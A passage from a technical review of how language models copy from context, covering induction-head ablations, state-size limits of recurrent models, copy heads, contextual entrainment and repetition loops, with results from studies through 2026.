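Sabry and Belz added extra copying to the training data by inserting snippets into ordinary text from the Pile. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and compared them with models trained only on natural text, using the same amount of computing for both.

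In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and higher peaks, so the paper's general claim that snippets reliably increase induction activity doesn't fit its largest models well. The snippets made almost no difference on standard benchmarks at any size. On simple tasks such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model did best when trained only on natural text.

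The researchers then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Copy snippets, induction heads removed | Copy snippets, random heads removed |
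|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing the top induction heads hurt models trained only on natural text more than models also trained on the snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be easy to detect without being "load-bearing", or necessary for the model's performance. They suggest that training on the snippets produced several heads that could stand in for one another, so removing some of them did less harm.

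The general point is sound, but these experiments support it only moderately well. Removing random heads improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, a change almost as large as the damage from removing its induction heads. Many of the removed induction heads also weren't copying heads. For example, the researchers removed 30 heads, one per layer, from each 1-billion-parameter model, but only 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model and only 6 in the model trained with snippets. The natural-text model's performance may have dropped more partly because it lost twice as many heads that copied. The snippets also replaced some natural text in training, and the models trained with them had worse perplexity on ordinary text at every size.

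Şahin and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, a model that copied without the usual attention pattern. Before settling on HAPAX, they tried a loss penalty on any head that attended to the token after an earlier match. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to read the needed information from a neighboring position.

### Limits of scale

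The experiments that intervened in training used much smaller models than those in wide use in 2026. Armeni, Olsson and their colleagues only observed the 12- and 13-billion-parameter models they studied. Sabry and Belz used models with at most 1 billion parameters and a context of 1,024 tokens, so their results may not apply to models that retrieve information from long documents.

The largest HAPAX model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 52.4 billion tokens. It averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks with ordinary examples, compared with 23.0% for a standard model of the same size. When the answer was kept out of the examples, HAPAX averaged 30.3% and the standard model 18.4%. HAPAX's advantage on these tasks therefore extended beyond the 1-billion-parameter models, but both of the larger models still did poorly on many tasks. The standard model, for instance, translated only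 4.3% of Polish words correctly. Neither can be used to test whether copying is necessary for abilities that appear only in larger models, such as following a long chain of reasoning that keeps returning to earlier steps.

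## How does a model's architecture limit copying?

A transformer's memory grows with its input, but a recurrent model can copy only what fits in its fixed-size state. In most experiments, recurrent models fail long before they reach that limit because they haven't learned to use the memory they have. Ordinary transformers also copy less well than they could.

### The limit set by a fixed-size state

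Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive the limit by counting. When a recurrent model reaches the end of a text, everything it has retained about that text is in its state. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values, so the model can go on to write at most 2ᵇ different copies. But a vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ different strings of length L. If all of them are equally likely, then:

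P(error) ≥ 1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

To copy every string of L tokens exactly, the model needs a state of at least L log₂ D bits, where D is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so 1,000 random tokens take about 15,600 bits. A model whose state is 20 bits too small can copy at most one string in a million. Extra parameters don't help, because training fixes them before the model reads the string.

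English needs fewer bits because much of it is predictable. A model that predicts a text well only has to store the information it couldn't predict, which surprisal measures. If surprisal averages 5 bits per token, an ideal code stores 1,000 tokens in about 5,000 bits.

The same reasoning limits partial copying, which repetition tests measure. On average, a state of b bits can reduce the total surprisal of a random text by at most b bits. A 10,000-bit state would therefore leave at least 5,600 of the 15,600 bits, so the repeat surprisal would be at least 36%.

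Actual states are usually much larger than these tests require. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The LSTM that kept only the gist of a noun list had 1,840 numbers in a hidden state, or almost 59,000 bits at that precision. Ten nouns need fewer than 160 bits, so the LSTM's failure must have a cause other than the size of its state.

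### How a two-layer transformer can copy long strings

A transformer avoids the limit by storing a key and a value for every token in its context. Jelassi and colleagues show how two layers can use this memory to copy very long strings. Their design extends the induction circuit so that it matches the last n tokens instead of one:

1. In the first layer, each head averages the tokens in a short window that ends at the current position. One window covers one token, the next covers two, and so on. Differences between these averages recover the individual tokens. For example, three times the three-token average minus twice the two-token average gives the token two places back.
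2. Each position then stores the n tokens before it as its key and its own token as its value. It also forms a query from the n most recent tokens, including its own.
3. In the second layer, one head finds the earlier position whose key matches the query and outputs the token there.

The first n tokens of the copy have too little before them to match, so the model finds these by position.

The method can make a mistake only if the same run of n tokens occurs twice in the original. In a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D, the probability of such a repeat is less than L²/Dⁿ. With 300 random letters and n = 5, it is below 300²/26⁵, or about 0.8%. Matching one more letter divides this bound by 26 but adds only a fixed amount to the network's width, so the length the model can copy grows exponentially with its width.

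### What models learn when trained to copy

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained models to copy random letters. They compared transformers with Mamba, one of a family of recurrent designs called state-space models. Both had about 160 million parameters. They also trained an LSTM with about 40 million parameters, the largest they could get to train well.

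To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task. Limited storage can't explain Mamba's slower learning, because 300 random letters contain about 1,400 bits and its state had hundreds of thousands of numbers.

After training on strings of up to 50 letters, all the models could copy strings of that length. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. One transformer, which used the short attention windows of the two-layer design, copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

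This transformer seems to have learned a similar method. Repeating a run of up to four letters within a string hardly changed the model's accuracy, but repeating a run of five or more lowered it. This is the expected result if the model finds its place by matching about five letters.

The researchers then compared pretrained Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, from about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, and Mamba had slightly lower perplexity. Each prompt contained two copies of a passage and the first word of a third copy. For long web passages, even the smallest Pythia model completed the third copy much more reliably than the largest Mamba model.

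Shuffling the words lowered both families' copying accuracy, but Mamba's fell more, and even its largest model never copied a 300-token passage correctly. This fits the idea that predictable text takes up less of a fixed-size state. But one error was enough to fail a passage, so a score of zero doesn't mean Mamba retained nothing.

### Rare word pairs in ordinary text

Natural text can also be used to test copying. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) looked at tokens that were the second in a pair seen earlier in the context but no more than 1,250 times in training, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the pair. These tokens made up 6.4% of the Pile but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between transformers and several designs without attention.

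One of these designs is RWKV, which is usually described as recurrent. At about 360 million parameters, its perplexity on recurring rare pairs was 3.82, compared with 1.98 for a transformer. On all other tokens, it did slightly better than the transformer (10.51 against 10.62).

Newer recurrent models have a smaller but similar weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, tested four of them against a transformer, all with about 340 million parameters and the same training data. Linear attention stores information in a matrix S, to which each token adds the product of a key k and a value v. A query q then reads from it:

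S_t = S_t₋₁ + k_t v_tᵀ

output = S_tᵀ q_t = Σ (q_t · kᵢ) vᵢ

If the query matches one key and is perpendicular to all the others, the output is exactly the value stored with that key. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular keys. With more keys than that, some overlap, and the output includes parts of other values. The newer models limit this interference by letting old contents fade, by replacing what is stored under a key instead of adding to it, or by doing both. DeltaNet uses replacement, and Kimi Delta Attention uses both.

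The table shows how much higher their loss was than the transformer's, in nats.

| Predicted tokens | DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pair last seen 1–511 tokens back | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Rare pair last seen at least 512 tokens back | +0.46 | +0.33 |
| All tokens except recurring rare pairs | +0.04 | −0.02 |

A gap of 0.46 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in probability. The gap was largest when the word to be copied was far back in the text and an exact cue, the token before it, was repeated. When a rare token recurred at least 512 tokens later, the four recurrent models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse than the transformer if the same token preceded it both times, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse if the preceding token was different.

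Ordinary questions can hide this difference. In one test, Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answer in a document and asked a trivia question about it. The transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, these figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

### Capacity that training leaves unused

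Lindqvist and Orvieto also measured how much a linear-attention layer can hold when trained specifically for recall. The model had to learn random pairs of tokens from its context and give the second token of each pair when shown the first. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them reserved for the answers, it could retrieve about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state. Changing the number of parameters had much less effect than changing the size of the state.

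Each answer carries 12 bits, so this is about 0.4 bits per number, while computers typically store each number in 16 or 32 bits. Practical capacity is therefore far below the limit from counting, but still large. A single layer with the state size used in their language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens.

With ordinary language-model training, the transformer learned to copy from its context, but a typical linear-attention model did not do so reliably until the researchers fine-tuned it on copying. It could then reproduce long passages accurately. Recurring rare pairs made up only 1.7% of the tokens in their data, which may be too few for the model to learn copying from.

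The researchers tested this by repeating sentences within the training text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. Using both methods for the last 20% of training closed the gap with the normally trained transformer on distant rare pairs, but made general prediction slightly worse. Much of the difference between the architectures therefore seems to lie in how easily they learn to copy.

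### How far back Mamba-2 can recall

Recurrent models can also fail because they retain too much. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid a five-digit passkey in long filler text and asked Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens to recall it. All but the smallest were nearly perfect up to that length, but they did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000 tokens, even when the passkey was near the end of the text.

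Mamba-2 failed to recall even a recent passkey in long texts, which forgetting old text would not explain. Chen and colleagues found that some heads retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. The state was large enough for the model to do well in training without learning to forget, so in longer texts the old contents interfered with the new.

Training on longer sequences greatly improved recall. A model with 370 million parameters then recalled the passkey almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens. Across several model sizes, the maximum recall length grew exponentially with the size of the state, by a factor of about 1.37 for each additional million numbers in the state.

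This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because a five-digit passkey contains fewer than 17 bits and more of the same repeated filler adds little to remember. Copying 256,000 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would require the model to store about 4 million bits.

*Mamba-3* (2026) reports that its newer model predicts ordinary text well at lengths where Mamba-2 predicts it poorly. This is evidence that the newer model handles long inputs better, but a model can have low average loss and still recall poorly, as RWKV did.

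### Reading a passage twice

A small memory is more useful when the model receives the query before the text it has to search. In one of their lookup tasks, Jelassi and colleagues gave models a few letters and asked what followed them in a longer string. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the letters came after the string, but handled longer strings perfectly when the letters came first, since they could then ignore everything that didn't match.

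Prompts often put a document before the question about it. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) repeated both, so that the model had already processed the question when it reached the document again. They also proved that when the input is repeated, a suitable recurrent model can find the items two lists share using memory proportional to the length of the shorter list, whichever list comes first.

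The paper reports an average gain of 11.0 percentage points for 16 recurrent models on six tasks that require finding information in a text. Two of the 16 are actually transformers, but excluding them changes the average only slightly, to 11.3 points. The two transformers gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. A fixed-size state can't explain their improvement, so much of the recurrent models' gain may have the same cause. One possible cause is that any left-to-right model processes the first copy of the document before the question.

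*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repeating the prompt helped in 47 of 70 tests and hurt in none. This experiment differs from a sentence-repetition test because it scores the model's answer, not the repeated text.

### Adding a copy head to a transformer

Even a transformer that can attend to its whole context may copy badly. In October 2026, Godey and Artzi argued that part of the problem is the output layer, which in their largest models turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens. During training, the error signal for these scores passes back through the smaller vector. In a model with 135 million parameters, this step removed more than 99% of the signal, measured by its norm.

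Their Copy-Paste Language Models have a second output, the copy head, which points to positions in the context. Like an attention head, it gives each position τ a weight α(τ). To get the probability of copying a token v, the head adds the weights of all positions that contain v:

p_copy(v) = Σ α(τ), over all positions τ where x_τ = v

The model then mixes this with the usual distribution over the vocabulary:

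p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocab(v) + λ p_copy(v), where λ = c(1 − s)

Here c is the probability that the normal output layer gives to a special "copy" token, and s is the probability that the copy head assigns to not copying because nothing in the context fits. Suppose the model has reached the second "repainted" in the walrus sentence. If λ is 0.8, and the copy head gives "most" a probability of 0.95 while the normal output layer gives it 0.1, then the final probability of "most" is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model when to copy.

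Models with 1.7 billion parameters, the copy head, and full attention in at least some layers predicted the second half of repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length. Standard models got worse as the distance between the copies grew, with loss reaching the 13.8 nats described earlier. The copy head also did some of the copying that attention does in standard models. On a short test sequence, models with the copy head had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models.

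So ordinary transformers of this size don't copy as well as they could, even when the text is well within reach of their attention. Two further experiments support the explanation based on the output layer. Most of the copy head's benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped its error signal from reaching the rest of the model. The copy head also gave no benefit in models that read text byte by byte, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the number of dimensions in their internal vectors. But each of these results comes from a single run at 135 million parameters.

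The improvement on ordinary text is modest. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention, perplexity on web pages fell from 9.17 to 9.06. Much larger models may also overcome the problem through more training, since the commercial models of 2026 copy random letters almost flawlessly. But letters are very familiar tokens, and copying tokens sampled at random from a whole vocabulary is harder.

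The most striking result is for a model whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens. The test hid a seven-digit number at one of eight depths in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Adding the copy head, which can point to any position, raised accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. The standard model could score little above one in eight, because in nearly all of these texts the number was within its window only at the last of the eight depths. The result therefore mainly shows the value of restoring access to distant text.

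With full attention, the copy head raised overall accuracy only from 49.7% to 54.8%. The versions with and without it were both close to 100% up to the training length of 4,000 tokens, and both failed completely at 16,000 tokens and above. The copy head helped most between these lengths, raising accuracy from 48% to 84% at 8,000 tokens.

The copy head also lowered the perplexity of a recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet. The head stores a key for every token, so the model's memory grows with its input, which is why this result doesn't contradict the counting limit.

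### Models that see both sides of a gap

All the models so far predict from left to right, so only the second presentation can benefit from the first. A masked language model instead fills in a hidden token using the text on both sides, which means that each copy can help predict the other. The usual score is pseudo-perplexity, for which the experimenter hides one token at a time:

pseudo-perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | all the other tokens)]

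Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, tested repetition in proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They took 1,000 natural protein segments and added a second copy to the end of each. In ESM2, a masked transformer trained on protein sequences, pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1, the lowest possible value. The same happened with random sequences of amino acids. Biologists use such scores to judge whether a protein is likely to function, so repetition can make a random sequence look like a functional protein.

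ProGen2, a left-to-right protein model, also became much more certain, but not completely, because the first copy was as hard to predict as before. If the first copy has a perplexity of 16 and the model predicts the second perfectly, the perplexity of the whole sequence is √16, or 4.

To confirm that ESM2 was copying, Kantroo and colleagues hid the matching amino acid in the other copy as well, and the model became uncertain again. Hiding a different position in the other copy didn't have this effect. When they replaced the matching amino acid with one that didn't suit the protein, ESM2 usually predicted the replacement, so copying could override what it had learned about real proteins.

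ESM2 could even use copies that matched only at every other position, so no two neighboring positions both matched. The n-token matching described above would fail on such sequences. The researchers suggest that the model aligns the two copies as wholes.

Other masked protein models were less affected. In CARP, which uses convolutions instead of attention, uncertainty collapsed only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. In a bidirectional model based on Mamba, uncertainty never collapsed, even when random units of five to nine amino acids occurred 32 times in a row. Nine random amino acids contain only about 39 bits, so a lack of storage is again an unlikely explanation. The models also differ in size and training, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

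## What happens when a sentence is repeated many times or in new surroundings?

Each time a sentence is repeated, a language model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, until that probability levels off. This effect is called self-reinforcement. Words from the context also become more probable in new surroundings, where the preceding words don't match those before the earlier occurrence. This is called contextual entrainment. Both effects help explain why models sometimes write the same sentence over and over, though such loops also have other causes.

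### A hundred repetitions of one sentence

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, then tested it on sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

Let pₙ(l) be the probability of token l on the nth repetition, p₀(l) its probability on the first presentation, and L the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues used three measures:

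- Average token probability: TPₙ = (1/L) Σ pₙ(l)
- Rate of increased probability, IPₙ: the share of tokens for which pₙ(l) > p₀(l)
- Winner rate, WRₙ: the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top prediction

All three measures rose almost steadily with the number of repetitions and then levelled off. IP was already above 90% after one repetition, so the other two are more informative about later repetitions.

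In the third presentation of the beekeeper sentence, the model can copy the first word as well as the others, because the context already contains the end of the sentence followed directly by its beginning. The context has no such example when the sentence ends for the first time, so nothing suggests that "The" will start it again.

The probability of sentences from books and Wikipedia rose faster than that of random tokens and levelled off at a higher value. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-reinforcement is usually stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with. Part of this difference may come from averaging probabilities instead of surprisals. A token whose probability rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 adds less than 0.01 to the sum of probabilities, although its surprisal drops by 13 bits. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.7, but its surprisal drops by only 2.2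 bits.

The difference also seems to depend on the model. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of a sentence in every model, and even strings of random tokens approached a probability of 1. The researchers suggest that larger models and much more training data explain the contrast with the earlier result.

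### How little has to repeat

In one example from Yan and colleagues, repeating "Answer is A" in the input raised LLaMA-7B's probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. To find out how much of a sentence must stay the same, they kept some tokens fixed and replaced the rest with new random tokens in every repetition. If they had kept only the first and last words of the walrus sentence, successive versions might read "Walruses gravel seven of Belgium" and "Walruses onto mint until Belgium".

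A single shared token was enough to start the effect. With two shared tokens, the probability of the later one increased each time the pair occurred, from about 0 to 0.4 if the tokens were adjacent and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them. The length of the gap made little difference. Larger models showed stronger effects, especially across gaps.

An induction head that matches the preceding token can explain the result for neighboring tokens but not the result across gaps, because there the token just before the target was different every time.

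Yan and colleagues looked for the origin of the effect in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, which they divided into windows of 1,024 tokens. The more often a word had already occurred in a window, the more likely it was to occur next. Learning this pattern lowers a model's surprisal in training, so it is plausible that the effect comes from the training text. But a word that has occurred ten times is also likely to be a common word, so ordinary frequency may account for part of the increase. The counts also cover single words, not whole sentences.

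The same tendency can help or hurt when a prompt contains worked examples. Repeating "Answer:" before each answer helps the model put its own answer in the right form. But after examples that all paired "Answer:" with "True", LLaMA-65B also answered "True" when asked whether a sentence about falling revenue was positive.

### Words that gain probability without a match

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short context before a question and measured how it changed the probability that the model would answer with a word from that context. The table shows four contexts for the unfinished text "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are".

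| Type of context | Example | Word measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The measured words became more probable in all five models (GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama). Their probabilities typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and rose by a factor of 10 to 100, a drop in surprisal of 3.3 to 6.6 bits. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

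Induction heads perform sequential copying, which requires the preceding words to match, while contextual entrainment only requires that the word appeared in the context. The random context is the clearest evidence for entrainment because nothing before "Promotion" could match the end of the question. In the banana example, "are" comes before both "white" and the missing word, so an induction head could contribute.

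Niu and colleagues then trained a mask to find attention heads in Llama 3.1 whose removal made the distracting word less likely relative to the correct one. For questions about capital cities, the mask selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The context raised the logit of the distracting city by 4.24 in the intact model, but by only 0.14 without those heads. Removing them lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks by at most about 3 percentage points.

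The mask selected different heads for different kinds of question, ranging from 30 heads for questions about national languages to 110 for questions about companies and their products. That is surprising if entrainment is a single mechanism that works on any word. Some of the heads may instead help the model determine what kind of answer the question needs.

Entrainment was stronger in larger models for random words but weaker for false answers. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the experiment on Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As model size increased, the logit boost for a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97, while the boost for a false answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30. Pythia models showed the same trends.

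Kukreja and colleagues suggest that the fall with model size may occur because larger models are better at recognizing when a copied answer conflicts with what they have learned. The fall can't mean that larger models are worse at copying, because the example of a false context puts "The capital of Germany is Munich" before "The capital of Germany is", which allows straightforward sequential copying.

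### Entrainment of whole sentences

In June 2026, Liu and Chu, in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea from words to sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. A prompt might contain the context "Paris is part of France" and the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" They then scored the context sentence as though it were the model's answer. If c is the context sentence, q the question and L the number of tokens in c, their measure is:

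entrainment = (1/L) Σ [log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)]

This is close to a two-presentation test with the question as the intervening text, except that the baseline is the same sentence after the question alone.

The context was a factual statement, a counterfactual one such as "Tokyo is part of France", or an opinion on a topic from the World Values Survey. Repeating the sentence raised its probability in all three conditions. Across six versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, the log probability of factual statements rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which is a factor of about 7.5 if the logarithms are natural. That is modest for an exact repeat, but these statements were already easy to predict, since a model can complete "Paris is part of" with "France" with little help from the context.

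The context also affected the models' written answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 answered 79.4% of questions correctly with no context, 44.7% after a true statement about something else, and 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% and 55.3% respectively. However, a true statement slightly improved the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Mistral, and it reduced the accuracy of the base version of Gemma more than a false one did.

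Sentence-level entrainment generally decreased with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the gain for opinions fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. False statements were the exception, and their gain increased slightly. Perhaps larger models assign a false sentence a lower probability without the context, which leaves more room for that probability to rise. Kukreja and colleagues found a steep fall for false answers, but the two studies measured different things.

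Turning off a shared set of 2% to 4% of the attention heads reduced the average gain from 2.02 to 1.11, while turning off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01. The practical benefit was smaller, with average accuracy in a distracting context rising from 60.7% to 64.5%, still well below the 77.5% that the intact models achieved without one.

### Telling entrainment from sequential copying

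The sentence-level formula can't separate entrainment from sequential copying, because it scores each word given the earlier words in the sentence. After "Paris is part", for example, an induction head can find those words earlier in the context and promote "of". Induction heads can help in this way with every word except the first, so some of the heads that Liu and Chu turned off may be ordinary induction heads.

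A two-presentation test can separate entrainment from sequential copying by including a permuted-text control. The drop in surprisal from new words to old words in a new order estimates entrainment, and the further drop when the original order is restored estimates sequential copying. When GPT-2 was given lists of ten arbitrary nouns, repeat surprisal was 96% for new lists, 58% for permuted lists and 2% for identical lists, so entrainment would account for 38 percentage points of the drop and copying for 56.

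The split is approximate, because a model's memory for the original order can hide some of the entrainment. A random permutation of ten nouns also preserves an average of 0.9 neighboring pairs out of the original nine, so the experimenter should choose an order that preserves none.

A repeated word can also be tested in unrelated sentences. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) used each of 21 words to complete four different sentences, with one, three or seven other items between them. By the fourth sentence, the word's log-probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruction-tuned ones. Only in the instruction-tuned models did the increase shrink as more items came between the sentences. Some of the increase may come from the models adapting to the task, because the context was empty before the first sentence. A better comparison would be with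 a new word in the fourth sentence.

### When more copies help less

In new surroundings, more copies of a word don't always make it more likely, despite self-reinforcement. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave three models up to 30 copies of a noun in a row. As copies were added, the noun's probability immediately after the block rose and then levelled off in all three. In a new sentence after the block, its probability typically rose at first and then fell. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for instance, it fell from 22.3% after three copies to 6.5% after 30.

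In 12 of the 13 models Wang tested, the nouns' average probability peaked before 30 copies, though in some it fell only slightly afterwards. Wang also reports a reliable decline in all 13 models, but this is weaker evidence because the statistic makes a decline almost inevitable. It subtracts each noun's probability after 30 copies from its highest probability at any number of copies, including 30, so the result can't be negative.

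In the four models that Wang examined more closely, the noun's average probability in the new sentence was still between 4.2% and 26% after 30 copies, compared with below 0.1% with no block. Entrainment remained, but the additional copies had weakened it, possibly because a long block makes another copy likely only as a continuation of the block.

### Why generated text gets stuck

Each word a model writes becomes part of its context, so repetition can lead to more repetition, particularly under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model continuing an article about a crater repeated one sentence about the crater's location until the example ended.

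By their account, such loops start because greedy decoding tends to produce sentences with high probability. Once the model has written one, it gives that sentence a higher probability the second time. If it writes the sentence again, the new copy raises the probability further, and soon the sentence is far more likely than any other continuation.

To test a remedy, they trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, with this loss for each repeated token:

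loss = −log(1 − |pₙ(l) − λpₙ₋₁(l)|)

When λ is 1, the loss is lowest if the probability stays the same from one repetition to the next. When λ is below 1, the loss is lowest if the probability shrinks each time. The training greatly reduced repetition in generated text without worsening perplexity. This supports the idea that self-reinforcement sustains loops, although the training may also have made loops less likely to begin.

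How a loop starts is a separate question. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences, and 82% of its greedy continuations eventually repeated. They then gave the model each repeated passage twice, with no other context, and let it continue. It produced the same loops, but with much lower confidence at first. The two kinds of loop relied partly on different attention heads. Two heads contributed to both kinds, but in the loops that had arisen without this prompting, they became most active only around the second repetition.

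This is consistent with something other than copying starting the loop and copying then continuing it. The difference in initial confidence is weaker evidence for two mechanisms, because the text leading up to the natural loops was still present.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that smaller reasoning models loop more than larger ones, and that models trained to imitate a stronger model often loop even when the stronger model rarely does. They attribute much of this to errors in what the models have learned. A model that fails to find the right next step may keep returning to an easier one.

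The role of induction heads is also uncertain. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes research that links loops to induction heads and to neurons that respond to repetition. However, *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that such neurons and induction heads were concentrated in different layers of Pythia and LLaMA.

In an informal experiment on GPT-2 Small, removing the six strongest induction heads increased local repetition by 0.31 on a score of repeated tokens within short windows. For example, the model's top prediction after "The capital of India is" changed from "home" to "India". Removing other heads at random had almost no effect on the score.

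That prediction looks more like entrainment than sequential copying, since "India" is in the prompt but never follows "is". Induction heads may normally favor a particular continuation over other recent words, so removing them would leave the cruder tendency to reuse any word. The result could also be a side effect of damaging a small model. Repetition declined again when the experimenter removed more heads. The result doesn't show that induction heads prevent the long sentence loops that Xu and colleagues studied.

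In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effect of a single word more directly, using speech models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted "purple", which had not occurred in the conversation, into a model's recent output and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repetitions in both models tested, Moshi and PersonaPlex. In PersonaPlex conversations that ended in loops, the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

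These results suggest that a loop can develop from a word the model happens to have used often. But if the insertions were adjacent, "purple" also followed "purple", so sequential copying could have contributed.

Kim and colleagues reduced looping by penalizing recently used words and changing how the models store old context. In replayed conversations of up to an hour, the share of runs with repetition fell from 65% to 0% in Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% in PersonaPlex. However, transcripts of the audio still showed repetition in 8 of Moshi's 40 runs. Penalizing recent words will reduce repetition whatever its cause, so the insertion experiment is better evidence of self-reinforcement.

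### Repeated phrases in conversation

People also repeat themselves, usually in short phrases with different words around them. In *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2022) studied 187 British conversations and collected phrases of at least three words that occurred at least three times in one conversation. They measured surprisal with GPT-2.

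On first mention, these phrases had 42% lower surprisal than the rest of the utterance. On later mentions the difference was 68%, and for phrases that included a specific noun it was 81%. The effect of repetition grew with the number of earlier mentions and faded quickly with distance. In one conversation, "might not be" averaged 4.73 bits per word on first mention, 4.01 when it was repeated 1,586 tokens later, and 2.70 when the speaker used it again 14 tokens after that.

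Copying from the context can't explain all of this pattern, although it resembles self-reinforcement. The version of GPT-2 in this study could attend only to the current utterance and the 50 tokens before it, and the researchers updated its parameters after every turn. When "might not be" returned after 1,586 tokens, its first mention was far outside that window, so any lasting benefit from it must have come through the updated parameters. When the phrase appeared again 14 tokens later, the model could still attend to the previous mention. Part of the apparent decay with distance may therefore occur because the model can't copy from mentions outside the window.

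## Do people predict a repeated passage as well as models do?

People predict a passage better when they read it again, but they improve much less than GPT-2 does. In the most direct comparison, Vaidya and colleagues had 100 people and GPT-2 predict words in the same repeated stories. People improved modestly with each presentation, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after one. When the researchers biased GPT-2's attention toward recent words, its predictions became more like people's, but it got worse at predicting ordinary text.

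### Five stories, repeated

The table lists the five story passages. One is slightly longer than the paper's stated limit of 100 words.

| Passage | Words | Presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in Florida trade stories about their lives | 65 | 3 |
| A summer at a farmhouse in the Hamptons | 61 | 3 |
| A tense wait in a situation room | 52 | 3 |
| Four aunts spy on the Kennedys from a beach | 107 | 2 |
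| A pastor recruits people in their twenties | 57 | 4 |

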